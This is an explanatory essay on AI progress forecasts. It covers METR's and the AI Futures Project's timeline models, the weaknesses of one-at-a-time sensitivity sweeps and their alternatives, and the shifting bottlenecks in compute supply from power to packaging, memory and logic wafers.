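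The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the 80%-success time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His co-author Eli Lifland shortened his doubling time estimate to 4.5 months. These and smaller changes moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

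### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought that the concept of time horizon was too poorly defined to settle the growth factor, and built a model without it. It has eight parameters and forecasts when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. Two equations describe it:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / (C · S))^v)

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it rises. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, a task takes no time once AI can do it, so people concentrate on the tasks that remain. If f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as many people. This is Amdahl's law, with human work as the part that AI can't speed up. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute add to research, and the difficulty exponent β sets how fast further software improvements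 get harder.

The second equation describes how automation spreads. C · S is effective compute, and E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The speed of automation, v, determines how quickly f rises as effective compute passes that point. f approaches 100% without reaching it.

METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. For the sweep, Kwa varied one parameter at a time across its range while drawing the others at random from theirs, and plotted the median year of 99% automation.

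| Parameter | Range | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 | Large |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Large |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Modest |
| Labor share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Modest |
| Total returns to inputs, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Modest |

β is powerful because its effect grows with progress. Once software has become 100 times as efficient, keeping up the same percentage growth takes four times the original research effort if β is 0.3, and 100 times if β is 1.

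The value of 1/v determines how much effective compute has to grow for automation to go from 50% of tasks to 73%. It has to grow 4.5-fold if 1/v is 1.5, and 67-fold if 1/v is 4.2. At the growth rates METR assumes for early 2026, when compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, 4.5-fold growth takes about seven months and 67-fold growth takes about 20.

The labor share matters less than many people would expect, given that it determines how much research speeds up when AI replaces human work. Kwa's explanation is that labor and compute both grow quickly, so it makes little difference which one gets more weight. With middling values from the ranges, compute grows 2.6-fold in the first year. The number of researchers doubles, and automation rises from about 38% of tasks to 60%, which multiplies the labor on each remaining task by another 1.5, so labor grows about 3.1-fold.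 If α and ζ add up to 1, research effort grows 2.65-fold with a labor share of 0.12 and 2.76-fold with a share of 0.35, so nearly tripling the share raises the growth of research effort by about 4%.

That result depends on compute continuing to grow. If compute stopped growing, labor would become the only source of growth in research effort, and the labor share would matter much more. Kwa's sweep does not test this case, because compute and staff follow fixed growth schedules in the model. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while staff double every year until 2029 and then grow 10% a year.

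The median date for 99% automation is 2032. Slow automation pushes it past 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6, and a β of 0.9 still gives 2034, so a later date would generally take high values of both 1/v and β. Kwa assumed that AI never does all of the work, that time horizon never grows faster than exponentially, and that one task cannot substitute for another, all of which should delay the date. The Cobb-Douglas combination of labor and compute should bring it forward, because it has no ceiling. Testing the model against earlier years would be hard, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

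Both influential parameters can be measured, at least in principle. METR suggests estimating how much AI already automates from randomized trials, from records of people working with coding agents, and from asking lab employees how much faster they work with AI. Repeating such studies over time, or giving old models the tasks people now give to new ones, would show how quickly automation spreads.

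### Anchoring the forecast on uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project came to agree with much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will outpace an exponential. They added two other ways of setting the threshold, coding uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

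Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, which is assumed to double at a steady rate. The simplest version has three parameters, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

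The evidence for these figures is uneven. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR believed this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's internal survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, up from around 1.25 in results from Anthropic employees seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

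A one-at-a-time sweep with these alternatives gives:

| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift | 2 | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20 | 32 | September 2028 |

(An uplift of 32 is the median in the full model, which the authors think is a little too high.)

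Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the Automated Coder by less than four months, because it adds only 0.7 of a doubling. Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 adds seven doublings, which would take more than two years at four months each. The largest remaining uncertainty is how much AI speeds up engineers today (uplift), which a good study could measure. In February, a member of the project had doubted that uplift would narrow the forecast much, because there was so little data on it.

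For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve relating a leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that the curve leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins and the share of compute a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

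In the full model, the time-horizon and revenue anchors directly set the level of capability that counts as an Automated Coder. For the uplift anchor, the forecasters enter the current uplift and its rate of increase, and the model calculates when AI alone could replace all the human programmers.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because the anchors share the rest of the model, including its compute projection, and the same people chose the parameters for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

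After adjustments for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their medians still differed by more than two years, and Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported faster progress than these forecasts had expected. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

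They then kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in these for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speedup then grew more slowly between May and November than in most of the simulations they had kept. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect this AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

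METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3-fold and threefold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. The August forecast still shows a limit of sweeps. If the parameter ranges or the equations nearly rule out a fast speedup, varying the parameters within those ranges will not show that one could happen.

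### Conversion assumptions and physical inputs

In models where AI does part of the research, the assumptions that move the forecast most are usually conversion assumptions, which set how much of one quantity a given amount of another produces. The difficulty exponent converts research effort into software efficiency. The speed of automation converts effective compute into finished research tasks, and the growth factor converts effective compute into time horizon. None of these is an input that a lab can increase, and neither is the requirement in the invented forecast.

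Spending growth ranked first in Hadshar's exercise, which compared two groups with very different views on spending and held the requirement fixed. If Hadshar had also varied the requirement over Epoch AI's range, which spans several orders of magnitude, spending might not have ranked first.

Physical inputs rank low partly because forecasters give them narrow ranges. Kwa's compute schedule has no range, so the sweep cannot test it. The AI Futures Project did not update its projections of compute and staff between December 2025 and August 2026, while its members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder moved by about two years. Halstead noted that AI investment now looked likely to be higher than those projections assume.

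When forecasters do change how they treat physical inputs, the date can move a lot. Lifland's median settings gave January 2027 for a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder in the project's April 2025 model, and December 2031 in its December 2025 model. The project traced this five-year delay to four changes:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizon grows | About 1 year |
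| Less speedup from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year |

Two of the five years came from physical inputs. Counting experiment compute changed the equations. The older model had no parameter for it, so no sweep of that model could have found its effect.

A conversion assumption can also determine how much a physical input matters. When research effort in Kwa's model grows 2.7-fold a year, as in the example above, software efficiency eventually grows 2.7-fold a year if β is 1 and about 27-fold if β is 0.3. Training compute grows 2.6-fold a year in both cases, so on a logarithmic scale it supplies about half of the growth in effective compute if β is 1 and less than a quarter if β is 0.3.

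## When does a one-at-a-time sweep name the wrong input?

A one-at-a-time sweep never changes two assumptions together, so it cannot show interactions, which are common in AI forecasts. The difficulty exponent in METR's model changes how much compute matters, and an exponential trend in the AI Futures Model gave 2034, 2042 or 2049 depending on the other settings. A sweep is fully reliable only for a linear model, where the same change to one assumption always has the same effect, whatever the values of the others. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% did not properly explore combinations of their assumptions. They could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of the papers.

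### Most combinations are far from the baseline

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric argument against one-at-a-time sweeps. Scale each assumption so that its range has length 1. Two assumptions then form a square, three form a cube, and ten form a ten-dimensional cube, in which each point is one combination of values. The baseline is at the center. Moving one assumption to the end of its range covers a distance of ½ and reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. Every point in the sweep therefore lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. For an even number of assumptions, k, the sphere fills this share of the cube:

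share = π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!)

(Odd numbers need a more general version of the formula.)

| Assumptions | Share of the cube inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 8 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The invented forecast has four assumptions and METR's model has eight. Even these shares overstate how much of the input space the sweep covers, because with ten assumptions it tests only 21 points, all on ten lines that cross at the center.

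A combination of assumptions can lie outside the sphere without any extreme values, so the rest of the cube matters even if many assumptions are unlikely to be extreme at once. If ten assumptions are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges, the chance that all ten fall in the middle half is 1 in 1,024. A typical combination is then about 0.9 from the center, nearly twice the sweep's maximum distance.

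A one-at-a-time sweep leaves most of the input space untested, but that alone is weak evidence that it names the wrong input. In a linear model, the sweep misses nothing because the points near the center determine the output everywhere else. The harm depends on how differently the model behaves in the untested region, and models with bottlenecks are among the worst cases.

### Two inputs that bind together

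Suppose the accelerator maker from the first section, which needs one processor and eight stacks of memory for each accelerator, has 1,000 processors and 8,000 stacks. This table shows how many accelerators it can build if either stock changes by 10%:

| | 7,200 stacks | 8,000 stacks | 8,800 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **900 processors** | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| **1,000 processors** | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
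| **1,100 processors** | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

A one-at-a-time sweep covers only the middle row and the middle column. Processors and stacks both limit production, and raising them together adds 100 accelerators. Raising either one alone adds none, so a forecaster who uses such a sweep and tests only increases would conclude that neither input limits production.

Testing decreases as well as increases gives a useful warning. Cutting either input by 10% lowers output by 10%, while raising either one alone changes nothing, so both bars in the tornado chart extend only to the low side. The elasticity is therefore 1 for a decrease and 0 for an increase, but a forecaster who summarizes each bar as a single elasticity loses this information. Output changes by 10% over a 20% change in the input, which gives an elasticity of 0.5 for each input, the same as under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights.

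Cases where several inputs bind at once are probably common. A company that plans well does not buy processors it cannot use, so it cuts its orders for whatever is in surplus until the quantities match. Raising any one input alone then adds little output, so the better a company plans, the more an upward sweep makes it look as if the company has no bottleneck.

The same problem appears in a milder form when inputs can partly replace each other. Suppose two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each:

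| Function | Gain from doubling one input | Gain from doubling both | Part of the joint gain that no single change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CES, σ = 0.2 | 17% | 100% | 66% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 41% | 100% | 17% |

One-at-a-time sweeps can miss similar effects in other kinds of models. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs. In a medical example from *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the probability of a disease rises steeply when the chances of a positive result on two tests increase together.

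The simplest remedy is a two-way sweep, which fills in a grid like the one above for a pair of inputs. It works well when the forecaster already suspects a pair. Otherwise, the forecaster has to sweep every pair, and ten inputs make 45 pairs. If three inputs bind together, raising any two of them still adds nothing, so two-way sweeps would miss them too. Covering every group of three would take 120 sweeps, and the results are hard to draw or interpret.

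### Sharing out the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the assumptions together. Its best-known measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide the variance of the forecast among the assumptions and their interactions. The first-order index of an input X₁ is

S₁ = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X₁] is the average output when X₁ is fixed at one value and the other inputs vary. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of X₁. The total index also includes every interaction that involves X₁. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned every input except X₁.

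The simplest bottleneck model is Y = min(X₁, X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Y has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 1/18.

If X₁ equals x, there is a probability x that X₂ is smaller. In those cases X₂ sets the output, which averages x/2. Otherwise the output is x. The average output is therefore

x · (x/2) + (1 − x) · x = x − x²/2

As x varies from 0 to 1, this average has a variance of 1/45. The first-order index of X₁ is therefore (1/45) / (1/18) = 0.4, and by symmetry X₂ has the same index. The remaining 0.2 is the share of variance due to the interaction, so each total index is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Sweeping either input upward on its own from a baseline where both are 0.5 would show no effect.

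Interactions account for more of the variance as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs of this kind, each first-order index is 0.06, each total index is 0.17, and interactions account for 43% of the variance. These indices have simple formulas because the inputs are identical. For a broader family of formulas built on the minimum, *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) found no compact expression, so analysts usually estimate the indices by simulation. They run the model twice with the same X₁ and new random values for the other inputs. If X₁ matters, the two outputs tend to be high or low together, and their correlation over many such pairs estimates S₁.

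The main difficulty is the number of runs. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, report that estimating one index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. Estimating first-order and total indices for d inputs takes n(d + 2) runs, where n is the size of the initial sample. With n at 10,000, METR's model, which has eight inputs, would need 100,000 runs, which is manageable for two equations. Estimating every interaction separately takes 2^d × n runs, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025). That is 2.56 million runs for METR's model and about 86 trillion for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model.

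For a slow model, an analyst can instead analyze a metamodel, a fast approximation built from a small number of runs. Iooss and Lemaître did this with a model of the cost of flooding from a river. Their metamodel, built from 100 runs of the real model, gave the river's flow a total index of 46%, against 48% from 70 million runs. A straight-line regression on 100 runs attributed none of the variance in cost to the height of the dyke, which had a total index of 18%. This is probably because a higher dyke prevents floods but costs more to build, so its effects partly cancel in a straight-line fit.

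### What Sobol indices miss about bottlenecks

Like the swings in a sweep, Sobol indices measure uncertainty, so they can miss a binding input whose amount is already known. Suppose a lab's contracts fix X₁ at 0.2, while X₂ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. X₁ is the smaller input, and so the binding one, in 80% of cases. But because X₁ is fixed, its index is 0, and X₂ has an index of 1.

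The indices are also weak evidence of whether there is a strict bottleneck. If the output is the product X₁ × X₂, as when compute multiplies software efficiency, each first-order index is 0.43 and the interaction is 0.14. The minimum has similar values, 0.4 and 0.2, even though increasing either input always raises the product.

A single sensitivity index for the milestone date can also hide changes over time in which input matters most. In *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025) computed indices for a battery's whole voltage curve. They gave more weight to moments when the voltage varied more, because an input that dominates while the output barely varies matters little overall. A forecaster whose model has a shifting bottleneck could calculate indices for effective compute in each year, which would show when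 one input's uncertainty starts to matter more than another's.

### Morris screening

Morris's method repeats a one-at-a-time sweep from several starting points and needs much less computation. It records the average size of each assumption's effect and the standard deviation of that effect across starting points. A large standard deviation means that the assumption has a curved effect or interacts with another assumption. The method cannot distinguish between these, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes its conclusions as qualitative. In Iooss and Lemaître's flood model, 45 runs from five starting points were enough to show that three of the eight inputs had no influence.

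Screening can estimate how often each input binds if the steps are small. In the minimum model, a small increase in X₁ raises output by the same amount if X₁ is the smaller input, and has no effect otherwise. The average effect per unit of increase is therefore the share of starting points at which X₁ binds, which is 0.5 for each input. In the contract example, where X₁'s Sobol indices are 0, a small increase in X₁ would raise output in 80% of cases. A large increase can carry an input past the point where it stops binding. Morris's original method often uses large steps, which suit its purpose of finding assumptions that do not matter.

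Forecasters who have already run a Monte Carlo simulation can get some of this information without running the model again. A scatterplot of the forecast against each assumption shows which assumptions matter on average. Selecting the runs that reach the milestone early and checking which values they share can reveal combinations of assumptions that lead to an early date. Saltelli and colleagues found that medical papers often included both a Monte Carlo simulation and a tornado chart, but didn't use the simulation to rank the assumptions.

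### Ranges chosen by taste

Varying all the inputs together does not help if their ranges are wrong. In the minimum model, suppose a forecaster is optimistic about X₂ and gives it a range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The first-order index of X₁ rises from 0.40 to 0.62, and X₂'s falls to 0.24. The wider range makes X₂ look less important because X₂ never binds at the added values.

Forecasters may also have reasons to prefer narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide result, which may tempt modelers to "massage" the ranges until the result looks acceptable. They recommend sensitivity auditing, which includes checking whether the modeler has inflated or shrunk any ranges. This check requires documented sources for each range and someone other than the modeler to read them.

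Even a documented range can miss the true value. In a set of slides, Saltelli describes how the safety model for the Yucca Mountain radioactive waste repository, which had 286 sub-models, assumed that water would pass through the rock very slowly. Later evidence suggested that the rock's permeability might be 10,000 times higher than assumed. Sampling a range more thoroughly cannot find a value outside it, so only evidence from outside the model could have caught this error.

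### Inputs that move together

A one-at-a-time sweep can test a combination of inputs that would never occur. When a lab's budget grows, it buys more chips, secures more power and hires more people. If chips and power bind at the same time, raising either one alone by 50% adds no output, but a larger budget that buys 50% more of both raises output by 50%. The sweep would understate the importance of money.

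Standard Sobol indices assume that inputs are independent. If a model's only inputs, X₁ and X₂, always have the same value, learning X₁ settles the output, so its first-order index is 1. But learning X₂ also settles the output, so the total index of X₁ is 0. Both values follow from the definitions, but together they can't be used to rank the inputs. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that there is no longer a unique way to divide the variance when inputs are correlated. The AI Futures Model has this problem because the AI Futures Project specified correlations between how quickly AIs improve at coding and at research taste.

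Shapley effects, an idea from game theory, give each input a share of the variance it contributes jointly with others. Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, found that a metamodel makes them practical to calculate. In the example with two identical inputs, each would get half of the variance. This division is fair, but it does not show whether chips or power would run out first if one fell behind.

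Grouping the inputs under one budget assumption is often simpler. The forecaster lets chips, power and hiring follow the budget and records the combined effect. To find which input binds, the forecaster then holds the budget fixed and moves money between inputs. If shifting 5% of the budget from hiring to chips raises output, chips were the tighter constraint. The test requires a rule for how spending turns into each input, and it will mislead if extra money cannot buy more chips that year.

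### Missing inputs and built-in answers

A sweep cannot identify a bottleneck that the model leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only resource that drives algorithmic progress, so no sweep of its model could show that researchers were the bottleneck. The paper acknowledges that the model is accurate only if compute is the main constraint. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, by contrast, counted only labor. Sweeps of these two models could support opposite conclusions about what limits software progress, even without any disagreement over evidence.

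A sweep can also omit an assumption because nobody noticed it. The April model implicitly assumed that steady growth in software efficiency never gets harder, so a lasting twofold speedup in research would double the growth rate forever. This sets β to 0 in METR's notation, below the range that Kwa considered plausible. The project's forecasters said they had not realized they were making this assumption.

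One remedy is to vary the production function too. With a CES function, moving σ from 0 to 1 covers the range from the strict minimum to Cobb-Douglas. But the forecaster has to vary σ together with the inputs. If labor and compute both start at one unit, output is 1 for every value of σ, so a one-at-a-time sweep gives σ a bar of zero length. With ten times the labor and the same compute, output rises from 1.00 to 3.16 as σ goes from 0 to 1.

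Comparing separately built models can test more of the structure, but building them takes more work. METR concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification, since its own, much smaller model gave similar dates. This is good evidence that the extra detail was not driving the forecast, but it doesn't show how a data shortage or a shock to compute would affect the dates, since both models leave out data shortages and take compute growth as given. In December 2025, Lifland used his judgment to allow for such gaps, moving his median from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

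### What the remedies cost

For a model with ten assumptions, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Model runs | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time sweep | 21 | Effects near the baseline | Interactions |
| Two-way sweeps of all pairs | 180 more | Two inputs that bind together | Three inputs that bind together |
| Morris screening, ten starting points | 110 | Assumptions that are safe to fix, and signs of interaction | Which assumptions interact |
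| Sobol indices, n = 10,000 | 120,000 | The size of each effect, including interactions | Which input binds now, if its value is already known |
| Grouped inputs | 2 per group | The joint effect of inputs that move together | Which member of the group binds |
| Comparing model structures | A new model each time | Answers built into one production function | Assumptions that all the models share |

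The methods work best in sequence. Iooss and Lemaître first screened their flood model, fixed the three inputs that had no effect, and then calculated Sobol indices for the other five. They consider quantitative methods practical only up to a few tens of inputs, so a model the size of the AI Futures Model would benefit from the same first step. A forecaster should also run two-way sweeps of any inputs that a lab buys in matched quantities, such as chips and power, because these are the most likely to bind together.

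## Which physical input limits the supply of compute, and why does it change?

A lab buys chips and power in matched quantities, but the two lie at opposite ends of a long supply chain. A handful of industries determine how fast compute grows, though most of the forecasts described so far take that growth as given. The industry holding back the others has changed several times since 2023.

### From silicon to electricity

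An AI chip begins as a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints the circuits that do the calculations. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. The buyer installs the finished chip in a data center, which needs a building, cooling, network equipment and a lot of electricity.

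Each chip design fixes how much it takes from each supplier. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, and Nvidia cannot ship it with less. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so a one-gigawatt (GW) site can run roughly 590,000 of them. Over a year or two, the number of new chips that labs can use is therefore close to a minimum:

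usable new chips = min(logic ÷ logic per chip, memory ÷ memory per chip, packaging ÷ packaging per chip, new power ÷ power per chip)

The formula compares a year's new chips with a year's new power because factories limit how many chips the industry can make, while power limits how many can run at once. It is only approximate because, for example, operators can switch off old chips to free power for new ones, and designers can choose chips that use less memory.

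A count of finished chips does not show which input limits supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two accelerators can differ greatly in the memory, packaging and logic they use. An analyst has to convert sales of each model into the components it contains.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. The compute in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, a run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 probably took. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

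| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

(Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training, which limits how many steps fit into a run.)

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 GW.

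Epoch AI used forecasts from utilities and analysts to see whether a company could get that much. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring this to around 90 GW by 2030. Non-AI computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. The largest AI company might control a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW.

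For chips, Epoch AI estimated how many advanced wafers TSMC and others would make by 2030 and how many would go to AI. It assumed that AI chip output would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with planned growth in packaging and HBM. One lab might own 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of those for training. The median result was a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times what the trend required.

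Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that power was likely to bind first, followed by chip manufacturing. That order is far from certain because the ranges for power and chips overlap heavily. If each range is an 80% interval on a logarithmic scale and the two are independent, chips would bind before power about one time in four.

### Power grew faster than the forecast assumed

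Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centers worldwide at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, which equals the 2024 forecast for the United States alone in 2030. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers. If electrical capacity is divided the same way, US sites already had about 22 GW by the end of 2025. The 2024 forecast, which started at 3 GW and grew by 47% a year, gives only 6.5 GW for that date. The two estimates may not count exactly the same equipment, but a threefold gap is too large to explain that way.

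Individual sites have grown quickly too. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of at least 1 GW were due to come online in 2026, each run by a different company. In 2024, Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, which is a 2.3-fold increase per year.

Epoch AI deliberately assumed that power would not grow beyond what utilities and analysts forecast, but it also explained why it might. An H100 cost about $30,000, and building and fueling enough gas generation to run it would have added about 20%. Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. A company that has already paid for the chips can afford far more than the usual price for electricity, so it will look for power that utilities haven't planned for. Labs can also ease the power limit at any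 one site by dividing a training run among several, and Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

### Packaging, then memory

The 2024 analysis was better on the near term. It named packaging and HBM as the immediate limits on chip production, and both became binding in turn. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component went to the four leading US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025 they took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded it quickly:

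| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |

The research firm TrendForce expected the shortfall in packaging to shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. TSMC had announced growth of 60% a year.

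As the packaging constraint eased, HBM became the bottleneck. The four designers' share of the world's HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and they used nearly all of it in the second half of the year. By May 2026, all three suppliers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

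Those offers are stronger evidence of a shortage than AI companies' share of supply. Suppliers make HBM and CoWoS packaging almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would take nearly all the output even in a glut. Their share is more informative for logic, which phones, PCs and network equipment also need. The four designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Logic factories were busy, but a chip designer short of logic could outbid a phone maker, while one short of HBM had to wait for new capacity. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint for this reason.

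(Epoch AI's estimates have sizable errors. One has the four designers using over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and another has their share easing to 80–85% as TSMC expanded.)

Spending moved the same way. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI gives two ranges for each share, and one of them is a one-at-a-time sweep:

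| | Memory's share | Varying only memory's cost | All costs at opposite extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% |
| Late 2025 | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |

The ranges for memory's share of cost in the two periods do not overlap in the sweep, but they do when every cost is set to an extreme. The rise in that share is probably still real, because it could disappear only if the errors went in opposite directions in the two periods. A larger share does not by itself show that memory was the binding input, because the newer chips also carried more memory.

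### Logic becomes scarce as well

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis mentioned the possibility that AI chips would dominate TSMC's most advanced production, but left it out of its main forecast. Something close to that has happened. In 2023 Apple took about 90% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process (N3). In 2026 AI accounts for just under 60% of N3 output, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a projection of 86% for 2027.

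SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote in 2026 that the large cloud companies would spend even more if there were enough advanced logic and memory. It described packaging and data center power as earlier constraints. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a similar account on an earnings call early that year, quoted in the newsletter Stratechery. He said that when he asked cloud companies about power, they told him they had planned for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. A supplier benefits from saying that demand exceeds supply, but these customers also had reason to complain about whatever was actually delaying them.

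More logic wafers for AI can still come from those now used for other products. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of smartphone N3 wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The Decoder adds that the wafers alone would not be enough, because each chip would also need memory. As AI's share of N3 wafers approaches 86%, fewer phone wafers will be left to buy, and logic will become a harder limit, more like HBM.

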